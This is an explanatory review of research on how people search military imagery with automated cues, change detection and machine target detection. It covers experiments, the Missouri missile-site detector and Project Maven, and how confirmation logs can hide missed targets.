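A see-through headset can show a soldier cues directly over the landscape. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) and Yeh and Wickens (2001) tested such cues in simulated battlefield scenes. The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but made them more likely to miss targets that had no cue, including some of higher priority.

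The overall hit rate understates the harm from these misses when the unmarked targets matter more. Suppose a scene has nine trucks and one missile launcher, and the detector marks only trucks. If cues raise the hit rate on trucks from 70% to 90% and lower it on the launcher from 70% to 40%, people find an average of 8.5 of the ten targets instead of 7. But if a unit values each truck at 1 point and the launcher at 10, it gains 1.8 points on the trucks and loses 3 on the launcher.

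In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues attribute the extra misses to clutter. They note that cues in the headset helped more than cues on a separate display below the line of sight, but that drawing them over the scene disrupted the detection of small uncued targets. Both displays showed cues, so the presence of a cue can't by itself explain why people missed more of these targets with the headset. The symbols may have covered small targets, or held people's attention more strongly because they were in the middle of the view.

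If the symbols hide targets, making them smaller or letting people turn them off should help. If the symbols hold people's attention, people could still neglect the rest of the scene after turning them off. In the radar experiment by See and colleagues, people could turn the boxes on and off as often as they liked, but they were no more accurate with cues than without them.

Warden and colleagues measured how much headset cues help when they are always right. They placed 32 objects made of toy blocks around a room, and 24 people looked for one at a time. An arrow pointing to the object cut the average search from 10.2 seconds to 4.9 and errors from 19% to 7%. A picture of the object helped much less than the arrow, so knowing where to look was more useful than being reminded what to look for. The trials with cues had no uncued targets. Warden and colleagues suspect that some people followed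 the arrow without checking the object.

### Real analysts and real images

Professionals have also used cues on real radar images in flight. *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense* (Riegler, Stewart and colleagues, 1998) reports a survey of four operators on an American surveillance aircraft whose software drew boxes around possible missile launchers. All four called the information useful, and three wanted the software to show a confidence level for each detection. Nobody counted how many launchers they found or missed. The operators' approval is weak evidence that the boxes improved their searches, because the volunteers in the radar experiment became more confident without becoming more accurate.

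The overhead experiments have each had to give something up:

| Experiment | People | Images | Baseline for unmarked targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues (1997) | 12 volunteers with no operational radar experience | Real radar stills | Collected but not reported separately |
| De Maio and Becker | 12 Apache aviators | Simulated infrared scenes | Approximate, from searches without a detector |
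| Riegler and colleagues | 4 surveillance operators | Real radar images in flight | None |
| Kneusel and Mozer | People recruited online | Real satellite photographs | Yes |

None of these experiments tested imagery analysts at their normal work. The aviators come closest to analysts in skill, but they worked with computer-generated vehicles in good viewing conditions. The radar volunteers had real images, but many analysts would know from experience what a launcher looks like among trees.

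The restaurant searches by Kneusel and Mozer, described earlier, are the only ones in the table that used a neural network. They also give the fairest comparison for targets without a box, and they showed no sign that boxes made people miss more of those targets.

Targets were common in all the experiments that counted hits. For example, every radar image contained the launcher, and three-quarters of the Army scenes contained at least six vehicles. The results may therefore not apply to analysts who rarely see a target.

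## Does automated change detection help people see what has changed?

Analysts often have an earlier image of the same place. If they could easily see what had changed since then, they wouldn't have to search every new image from scratch. But people often miss even large changes, a failure psychologists call change blindness.

In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) showed ten people two alternating versions of a photograph until they spotted the difference, such as an object that moved or vanished. Each version appeared twice in a row, for a quarter of a second each time. In the main experiment, a grey screen appeared for 80 milliseconds between pictures.

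| Display | Average alternations needed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Grey screen, change to something people mention when they describe the scene | 7.3 | 4.7 s |
| Grey screen, change to something nobody mentions | 17.1 | 10.9 s |
| No grey screen | 1.4 | 0.9 s |

Some changes took more than 80 alternations, or about 50 seconds, to find. The changes people found slowly were slightly larger, on average, than the ones they found quickly, so size doesn't explain the difference.

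Normally, when an object appears or moves, the eye picks up a motion signal that draws attention to that spot. The grey screen makes the whole picture flash, so no single spot stands out. People have to check the scene part by part, starting with what interests them. In another experiment, people found the change much faster when given a word naming the changed object, so the changes were visible to people who knew where to look.

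### Two passes on one screen

Two satellite images side by side give no motion signal. A truck in the left image and the empty space in the right image are in different places on the screen, so the analyst doesn't see the truck vanish and has to remember it while looking across to compare. If the images appear one after the other with a blank between them, the blank hides the motion signal, as in the experiment.

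Alternating the two images in the same place, without a blank between them, restores the visual signal that draws attention to a change. This is often called "flicker" in imagery software, although a flicker experiment in psychology usually includes the blank, which hides the change.

Twelve people who weren't trained analysts compared pairs of aerial photographs and drone images, both side by side and alternating every 0.6 seconds. When the pairs had few irrelevant differences, people made significantly more correct detections with alternation and took up to half as long. With photographs taken several years apart, which had many irrelevant differences, they found 85% of the relevant changes with alternation and 80% side by side, a difference that could be due to chance. Alternation makes each difference flash, and the flash of one new building is much less useful when dozens of roofs, trees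 and shadows flash too.

### How software finds a change

Suppose a truck parks on a concrete apron between Monday's image and Thursday's. The software first aligns the two images by matching fixed points, such as road junctions, then shifting and stretching the Thursday image until the points coincide.

Next it corrects for the light. Say that Thursday was hazy, so that concrete has a brightness of 180 on Monday and 150 on Thursday, while tarmac has 60 and 54. Both pairs fit

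Thursday brightness = 0.8 × Monday brightness + 6

so the software subtracts 6 from every Thursday value and divides by 0.8. This returns the concrete to 180. The truck, which measured 70 on Thursday, becomes 80.

The software then subtracts one image from the other. The difference is about 0 on the bare concrete and −100 at the truck.

The software then applies a threshold. If random noise makes unchanged pixels differ with a standard deviation of 10, a threshold of 30 in either direction flags 0.27% of them, or 270,000 false pixels in an image of 10,000 by 10,000. The software therefore usually discards small, isolated clusters and marks or lists the rest. If it discards clusters of fewer than six pixels, it keeps a ten-pixel truck but loses a four-pixel car.

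Each step can go wrong. If the alignment is off by a pixel, every bright roof gets a thin false change along its edge. A 10-metre building casts a 6-metre shadow when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon and a 17-metre shadow at 30 degrees. A 30-metre tower seen from 20 degrees off vertical appears to lean 11 metres across the ground, and 11 metres the other way when seen from the opposite side. Aligning the ground can't fix this, because the software also needs the tower's height. Snow, leaves and crops change how whole fields look.

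The software also misses real changes. A truck under a camouflage net may look like the ground around it, and a truck that replaces a similar one leaves almost no difference. Slow changes can stay below the threshold too. If an earthwork changes the brightness by 10 between passes, no two consecutive images differ by the threshold of 30, though the fifth differs from the first by 40.

Some researchers have trained neural networks to learn which changes to expect, so that the software highlights only the unexpected ones. This could remove many false changes caused by season and light, but the software might also fail to highlight a truck that comes every week.

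### What radar can add

Radar records both the brightness of each pixel and its phase, which is the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo returned. Coherent change detection compares the phases in two radar images of the same scene.

When a truck drives over a gravel track, the track's brightness in a radar image hardly changes, because the gravel reflects about as much as before. But the wheels shift the stones, which changes the phase of their echoes. If the radar's wavelength is 3 centimetres and a stone moves 7.5 millimetres towards the radar, the round trip shortens by half a wavelength and the phase of the stone's echo shifts by half a cycle. Thousands of these small movements scramble the phases along the track.

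The software measures this for small groups of neighbouring pixels. For pixels of equal brightness,

coherence = √((average of cos θ)² + (average of sin θ)²)

where θ is the change in each pixel's phase. If four pixels all change by 40 degrees, the coherence is 1. If they change by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, it is 0. Undisturbed ground usually has high coherence, so a tyre track appears as a line of low coherence, even after the truck has left. (A group of nine pixels with random phases still averages about 0.3, so the software needs fairly large groups, which blur narrow tracks.)

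The method requires both images to have the same viewing geometry, resolution and polarization (the direction in which the radar waves vibrate), according to CATALYST, which makes image-processing software. It also produces false changes. Matzen, Haass and colleagues explain in *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility* that vegetation has low coherence in every comparison, so it always looks changed, while walls always look unchanged.

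One proposed remedy uses many earlier images to identify where changes can be detected, and masks the rest. An analyst would have to remember that the masked areas may have changed too. For example, a truck could have driven under the trees without anything showing on the display.

### How well radar analysts read change images

Matzen and her colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, tested groups of eight people on 20 pairs of real images. Each pair showed an ordinary radar image beside a coherent change image of the same scene. Half of the pairs contained a target, a particular type of change. Participants had up to 45 seconds per pair.

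| Group | Correct answers | Average time to answer | Time until the eyes reached the target area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional radar analysts | 74% | 9.5 s | 2.1 s |
| Others who use radar images regularly, mostly engineers | 70% | 14.5 s | 3.0 s |
| Novices | 57% | 22.4 s | 5.3 s |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the change images helped the novices little. The analysts were wrong on a quarter of the pairs, even though they usually looked at the target area within a few seconds. It's unclear how many of those errors were misses and how many were false alarms.

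Novices looked more at the target area when it was visually conspicuous, but analysts did not. The analysts seem to have learned to ignore striking but irrelevant features such as radar shadows. Matzen, Haass and colleagues report in *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition* that analysts and novices were equally accurate, at 83%, in a general search for Ts among Ls. The analysts' greater accuracy with radar therefore probably comes from knowing what radar images mean.

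Everyone in the experiment had the change image, so the results can't show how much it helped. The analysts also judged a fixed pair of pictures, whereas in their real work they pan, zoom and switch between scenes. *Eye tracking for dynamic, user-driven workflows* (McNamara, Divis and colleagues, 2017) describes how hard it is to track eye movements under those conditions.

### Lists, markers and replays

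The clearest evidence that marking changes can help comes from research on moving symbols on a map. Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John developed CHEX (Change History Explicit), a display for naval crews who monitor aircraft. It lists each significant change in a table, and selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map.

*Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) reports that, in its first experiment, students with only a map of current positions correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. Their confidence in their ability fell by 26% after they tried the task. A plain table of changes helped, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not help further. On a crowded map, people identified changes 40% faster with CHEX, the paper's change awareness tool, than with the circles.

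*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) then compared CHEX with instant replay. Thirty-five members of the public watched about 50 aircraft and reported changes such as a new arrival or a sudden loss of height. Five times in each 15-minute session, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. People with the replay tool could watch the missed period at 20 times normal speed.

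| Aid | Changes reported | Time to report a change while watching | Time to report a change after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 17 s | 23 s |
| Replay | 60% | 22 s | 32 s |
| CHEX | 100% | 1 s | 10 s |

The replay took time and didn't help people find more changes, but they kept using it more than 30 times per session. In a fast replay, the viewer still has to notice one small change among 50 moving symbols. When the software marked changed aircraft during the replay, people reported nearly 80% of the changes.

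Another group had markers that stayed on the map until people reported the change. This group missed few changes but made the most errors, because the markers showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so people often guessed. A mark on a satellite image has the same weakness if it doesn't show whether something arrived, left or moved.

These results come from the designers of CHEX, who tested only seven people per group. The simulation also had a record of every change, so the table was complete and had no false entries. Software that compares real images has to find the changes first, so an analyst's table would be longer and less reliable.

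### Comparing lists of vehicles

Software can also compare what analysts have found in each image instead of comparing pixels. The US Army tried this idea in the 1960s. *Change Detection in Aerial Photo Coverage as Influenced by Methods of Comparison* (Klingberg, Elworth and Epstein, 1969) describes an experiment in which 64 student interpreters had to compare ten pairs of photographs of an Army camp and report each military vehicle as new, gone, moved, replaced or unchanged.

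The researchers simulated a computer comparison for one set of students, who listed only the vehicles in the later photograph. The researchers matched that list against a separate reading of the earlier photograph. The table gives the share of vehicles whose status was correct in the final report, even if the vehicle type was wrong.

| Material for comparison | 5 minutes per scene | 15 minutes per scene |
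|---|---|---|
| Earlier photograph | 37% | 64% |
| Earlier photograph with vehicles marked | 40% | 62% |
| Sketch and written report of the earlier photograph | 28% | 49% |
| None (simulated computer comparison) | 66% | 68% |

The comparison with marked photographs is the most informative. In both cases, an interpreter had already read the earlier photograph without a time limit. The main difference is that the students with marked photographs had to do the matching themselves, which apparently hurt their performance a lot when they had only five minutes. With 15 minutes, most of the gap disappeared. Students who had interpreted the earlier photographs the day before also did better under time pressure, averaging 49% compared with 36% for the others.

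Matching lists can turn a missed vehicle into a false change. Suppose each reading finds 80% of the vehicles, independently of the other. Out of 100 vehicles that haven't moved, both readings find 64 and both miss 4. The remaining 32 are in only one list, so the computer reports them as new or gone. In practice, people tend to miss the same hard vehicles both times, which would reduce the number of false changes. The same problem would arise if a detector made both lists.

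### Do marked changes hide unmarked ones?

Nobody appears to have tested whether marking some changes in overhead images makes people miss the unmarked ones. The closest experiment described here is the comparison of side-by-side and alternating images, which also tested a change mask, a red overlay on everything the software classified as changed.

People found more changes with the mask. In pairs of four-second drone videos, the share of changes they found rose from 56% without the mask to 84% with it in the alternating view, and from 51% to 76% in the side-by-side view. The share of their reports that were correct also rose. But people always saw the mask after searching the same images or videos without it, so a second look with no mask might have helped too. The results also combine changes inside and outside the mask, so they can't show whether people missed more of the unmarked ones.

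Wrong words slowed people only slightly in the flicker experiments, even when half of the words named something that hadn't changed, and the slowdown could be due to chance. This may not hold for analysts. Every picture in the experiments had a change, and people had up to a minute to find it, whereas an analyst who checks a false mark can move on to the next image without searching further.

Some evidence also suggests that a table of changes can draw people's eyes away from the scene. *Supporting dynamic change detection* reports how long people looked at aircraft on a radar display in the 15 seconds after a change. In its second experiment, they looked at aircraft whose changes they missed for 0.3 seconds with CHEX and 1.2 seconds without it. For changes they detected, the times were 1.0 and 1.6 seconds. The differences were much smaller in the first experiment, where the times for missed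 changes were 0.6 seconds with CHEX and 0.7 seconds without it. As with AI marks on mammograms, looking less matters only if the software has left something out.

Change detection also doesn't reveal important objects that haven't changed. A missile launcher in the same place in both images produces no difference, so even a perfect change detector won't mark it, and alternating the images won't make it flash.

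Suppose an analyst has a 60% chance of finding the launcher in any one image. If the analyst fully searches four images and the searches are independent, the chance of missing it every time is 0.4⁴, or about 3%. If the analyst fully searches only the first image and then checks only the changes, the chance of missing it stays at 40% until the launcher moves. The real difference between the two methods would be smaller, because someone who overlooks a well-hidden launcher once is likely to overlook it again. A list of everything found so far, like the one the Army students' reports produced, would help analysts keep track of known launchers, but it can't include one that nobody has noticed.

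## How do people confirm machine detections in military imagery?

In many military systems, software now searches the images for targets, and an analyst or soldier accepts or rejects each detection. This step can remove false detections, but a launcher that the software missed will stay missed unless someone searches the rest of the image.

Researchers at the University of Missouri built a system to find surface-to-air missile sites in south-eastern China. It is one of the few such systems with a full public description, and SpaceNews reported on it in 2017. The researchers also had people search the same area without software, which makes it possible to count the sites the reviewers missed.

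### From satellite image to target list

A surface-to-air missile site usually has four to six launch pads in a ring, and the sites in this study were up to about 250 metres across. The software cut the images into about 66,000 tiles, each 1,280 metres wide, and moved a 256-metre window across each tile in steps of 64 metres. The windows overlapped, so a site that lay across the edge of one would fall inside another.

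A neural network then gave each window a confidence score. The researchers had only 94 Chinese sites outside the search area to train it on, so they rotated, flipped and shifted the pictures to make nearly 900,000 examples. They set the threshold for a detection at 99%. At a threshold of 50%, the network had wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the prepared test pictures without a site, but that rate would have produced about 59,000 false detections across the 19.7 million windows.

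One site usually produces detections in several overlapping windows, so the software grouped nearby detections, ranked the groups by their combined scores and discarded isolated detections.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Windows scored | 19.7 million |
| Windows above the threshold | 9,278 |
| Groups shown to reviewers | 2,079 |
| Real missile sites among them | 15 of the 16 in the area |

Reviewers saw the groups one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring group in each part of the area. They pressed one key to accept and another to reject, and could go back to correct the mistakes that repeated key presses tend to cause.

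In a military system, an accepted detection can become a target. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how computer vision helps American soldiers identify and choose targets, after which the software passes a strike request up the chain of command. In a 2020 exercise described in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

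Drone video goes through similar steps, except that the network scores each frame in turn and the software follows each box as the object moves. A truck that scores too low in one frame may pass the threshold in the next. But neighbouring frames look so alike that the score of a truck under trees may stay below the threshold for the whole flight.

### Small cut-outs and full scenes

A reviewer can work fastest with only a small picture of each detection. Defense Daily's *Images from Space for Maven Depend on Analysis of Tiny Field* reports remarks that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth made to a software company's forum as head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the American government. He said that images from space depend on the analysis of tiny fields of view.

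A cut-out may be enough to reject a shed that looks like a truck. A full scene gives the analyst more evidence, such as tyre tracks or other vehicles in formation. It may also show a launcher a few hundred metres away that the detector didn't mark, which a reviewer who sees only cut-outs can't find.

The Missouri system compromised by showing each candidate both in a close-up and in a box on its full 1,280-metre tile, so a reviewer could have noticed something outside the box. But the tiles covered at most 3,400 square kilometres, or 4% of the area. Reviewers also spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each candidate, while the people who searched without software took nearly 4 seconds to cover an area the size of one tile. The screen also seems to have had no way to report a site outside the box.

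### The missile sites that reviewers missed

Three students who averaged about 700 hours of experience with satellite images searched the area without software. Four people with no such experience and two with at least 1,000 hours reviewed the software's candidates. None of the nine was a professional imagery analyst at the time.

| Searchers | Average time | Sites found by each person, of 16 | False sites reported by each |
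|---|---|---|---|
| Three students without software | 60 hours | 15, 12, 14 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Four novices with software | 42 minutes | 15, 15, 11, 14 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Two experienced people with software | 43 minutes | 15, 15 | 0, 0 |

The novices found 86% of the sites on average, about the same as the more experienced students. After adjusting for 5,120 square kilometres that the network skipped because the images were too coarse, the researchers calculated that review was 81 times as fast as a full search. That figure counts only people's time. The network took about 13 hours to search the area, and people took 42 minutes to check its output. SpaceNews incorrectly says the computer searched the area in less than an hour.

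SpaceNews also says the software was as accurate as human analysts, at 90%. That number is an F1 score, which combines misses and false detections:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false detections + misses)

It belongs to the novices working with the software. If each site produced one candidate, the software alone had 15 hits, 2,064 false detections and 1 miss, which gives an F1 of about 1.4%. The reviewers did almost all the work of removing false detections, and did it very well.

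People who used the software had no chance to find the missing site. The network had detected it with 99.999% confidence, but in only one window, so the grouping step discarded it as a stray. All three students who searched without software found it.

This one site accounts for four of the novices' nine misses. Confirmation can also add misses, as in the other five cases, where novices rejected real sites that appeared on the screen. One novice made four of those five errors. That person rejected more than a quarter of the real sites shown, perhaps because only about one candidate in 140 was real.

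The two experienced reviewers accepted all 15 sites they saw. One of them was an author of the study and had prepared the briefing material from a list of known sites, so their result is weak evidence of what an ordinary expert would do.

The count of 16 sites may be slightly too low. Fourteen were on a public list beforehand, and all three students found the other two. The software also detected both new sites, one of which had a semicircular layout unlike any other Chinese site in the researchers' collection. A site that was missing from the list and that both the software and the students overlooked would not be counted.

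*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020) builds on this work by Marcum and colleagues and explores adding detectors for smaller objects such as launch pads and missile vehicles. This might prevent a site like the discarded one from being missed, since a launch pad found beside a lone detection would be a second reason to keep it.

Missile sites are large, fixed and fairly distinctive. Curt Davis, one of the researchers, told SpaceNews that North Korea's mobile launchers are a harder problem because they can hide in a cave and come out only to fire.

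### Project Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, is the best-known military programme of this kind. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the project's first product went to the Middle East that December and identified objects in video from ScanEagle drones. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested.

NGA took over the work on imagery in January 2023. Defense Daily (2023) reported that NGA Maven became a program of record that November, which gave it a lasting place in the budget. The name Maven now covers both the models that detect objects and Maven Smart System, the software in which soldiers and analysts see the detections. Palantir is the main contractor for that software.

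*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system as it stood in 2026. It draws yellow boxes around possible targets on satellite images or drone video. A user can select a target, compare the weapons that could reach it and order a strike from the same screen. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that oversight of the system move to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

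The system had about 20,000 users in 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*. CSIS suggests roughly 80,000 for 2026, but it calculated this from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. CSIS also writes that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. In September 2026, ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reported that the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgeting, so a growing share of its users may never look at a detection.

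Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that NATO's own version of the system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. NGA also buys analysis from companies. Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says* reports that 85% to 90% of the contracts in one such programme, Luno, use some form of AI.

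It is less clear what review these systems require. CSIS writes that analysts remain responsible for checking the AI's labels. But Breaking Defense reported in June 2025 that NGA had begun to mark some products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), and quoted Whitworth as saying that "no human hands" took part in preparing and sending them. Evidently, not every product requires human confirmation, though these reports are not orders to strike, and readers can at least tell from the label that a machine generated them. None of these accounts gives a minimum review time, or a rule about whether the reviewer must see the full scene or whether anyone must search images without detections.

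### Which published figures count misses?

The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024. The news service Nordot, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, or 30% in snow. If these are shares of all the tanks present, soldiers who only confirmed Maven's detections could have found at most about 60% of the tanks, fewer than they found by looking for themselves. But Nordot doesn't report whether the test involved searching whole scenes or naming a tank already in view, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

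The models have presumably changed a lot since then. NGA says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven has improved its models to "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it gives no numbers. CSIS also writes that the system has improved dramatically, without giving an error rate. NGA has announced a pilot scheme to accredit computer vision models, which could eventually produce performance figures.

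Most of the other public figures measure speed or volume. *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* (Defense Daily) reports that analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with computer vision. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Whitworth as saying that the time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes in one exercise. CSIS quotes an assessment that, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven Smart System matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff.

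| Published figure | What it measures | Does it count missed targets? |
|---|---|---|
| 86% of missile sites found by novices with software | Hits against a list of known sites | Yes, except for sites that everyone missed |
| Maven "about 80%" accurate in its first combat trials (Trajectory Magazine) | Identification of people, vehicles and buildings in video | Unclear |
| Maven about 60%, soldiers 84% (Nordot) | Correct identification of tanks | Perhaps |
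| 40% more imagery sorted in a year | Volume | No |
| Hours cut to minutes | Speed | No |
| More than 1,000 targets struck in a day | Output | No |

The exercises may not have tested thoroughly for missed targets. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the first in the series, in late 2020, used an inflatable tank in the open. This was a reasonable way to check that the parts of the system work together, but it is a poor guide to how often the software overlooks a tank under a camouflage net.

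### How a record of confirmations can mislead

A unit that uses such a system collects one kind of evidence automatically, the share of detections that people accepted. People may mistake a high share for proof that the detector works well.

Take the detector from the vehicle example and give it 10,000 images, 200 of them with one vehicle each. Suppose that reviewers judge every detection correctly. The bell curves give these results for the original threshold and for a much stricter one:

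| Threshold | Detections | Confirmed | Share confirmed | Share of all vehicles found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,140 | 160 | 14% | 80% |
| Much stricter | 43 | 33 | 77% | 17% |

At the original threshold, reviewers reject six out of seven detections and might well ask for a stricter setting. That setting looks far better in the log of accepted and rejected detections, although it misses five out of six vehicles. The missed vehicles don't appear in the log because it records only detections.

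In the Missouri study, the log of key presses would have contained the confirmed sites but not the discarded one. The researchers knew about the discarded site only because it was on their list, and without the three students who had searched everything, they would not have known that people could see it.

The same gap can affect training. NGA wants to put more analyst feedback into its models, and the Missouri researchers proposed feeding accepted and rejected candidates back into their network. This feedback should teach a detector to stop marking sheds, but it won't teach the detector to recognise a launcher it has never marked unless someone finds the launcher another way and adds it to the training examples.

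### Imagery that nobody would have viewed

Officials who favour machine search usually begin by citing the amount of imagery. CSIS quotes a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Taken literally, that means Maxar's images alone would require about 31,000 analysts working every day. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. NGA expects the amount of data to grow up to threefold over five to ten years.

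Without software, the hit rate on an image that nobody would have opened is zero, so even a mediocre detector is an improvement. Suppose an analyst has time to open 1,140 of the 10,000 images in the example. A random selection of that size would contain about 23 vehicles, and the analyst would find 17. If the analyst instead opens the 1,140 images that the detector selected, and confirms vehicles at the same rate as in the earlier calculation, the analyst would find 150. Real analysts choose better than at random, but they would have to choose extremely well to find that many without the detector.

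Sorting also does little harm here when the detector can't recognise a target. Without sorting, the analyst would have opened only about one image in nine, and so wouldn't have seen most of the launchers anyway.

The argument is much weaker for places that analysts already watch. Lopez's *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* reports an estimate by Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, that analysts may spend as much as half their time on familiar activities in familiar places. She wanted AI to take over some of that work so that people could search unfamiliar places. At an airfield that someone used to search every day, the machine's hit rate should be compared with that person's, not with zero. If the analyst now only confirms detections there, an unfamiliar launcher beside the runway may go unreported when a full search might have found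 it.

Whether the arrangement finds more overall depends on what analysts do with the hours they save. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, from the US military's media service DVIDS, describes Maven in one Army corps as a "digital spotter" that lets soldiers skip hours of watching video. Analysts may find things the software can't if they use that time to search elsewhere, but the unmarked parts of the video remain unwatched if they spend it confirming more detections. Whitworth said in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) that his main worry was the threats he or his analysts might miss.

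### Doubts about rapid confirmation

Whitworth has also described an Army goal for soldiers to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. One person would have 3.6 seconds per decision. In a cell of 20 people who shared the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, if every decision needed only one of them.

The Missouri reviewers took about a second to recognise a ring of launch pads, and were mostly right. Seventy-two seconds may therefore be plenty of time to confirm that a box contains a tank, but far too little to work out whether a pickup truck is carrying soldiers or farm workers, which usually depends on information outside the picture. CSIS argues that the system can speed up targeting without losing rigour because analysts can easily validate labels, but it cites no measurements of how often they approve wrong ones.

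Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. He describes a strike in October 2019 near the Syrian village of Barisha, where American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from work.

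In detection terms, this was a hit, because the vehicle was real and the software found it when people hadn't. If Barakat's account is right, the error came afterwards, when someone judged the vehicle to be a threat. One case can't show how often this happens, or whether the commander would have decided differently if a person had spotted the vehicle first. The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated but never released the results, so there is no public account of what checks anyone made between the detection and the attack.
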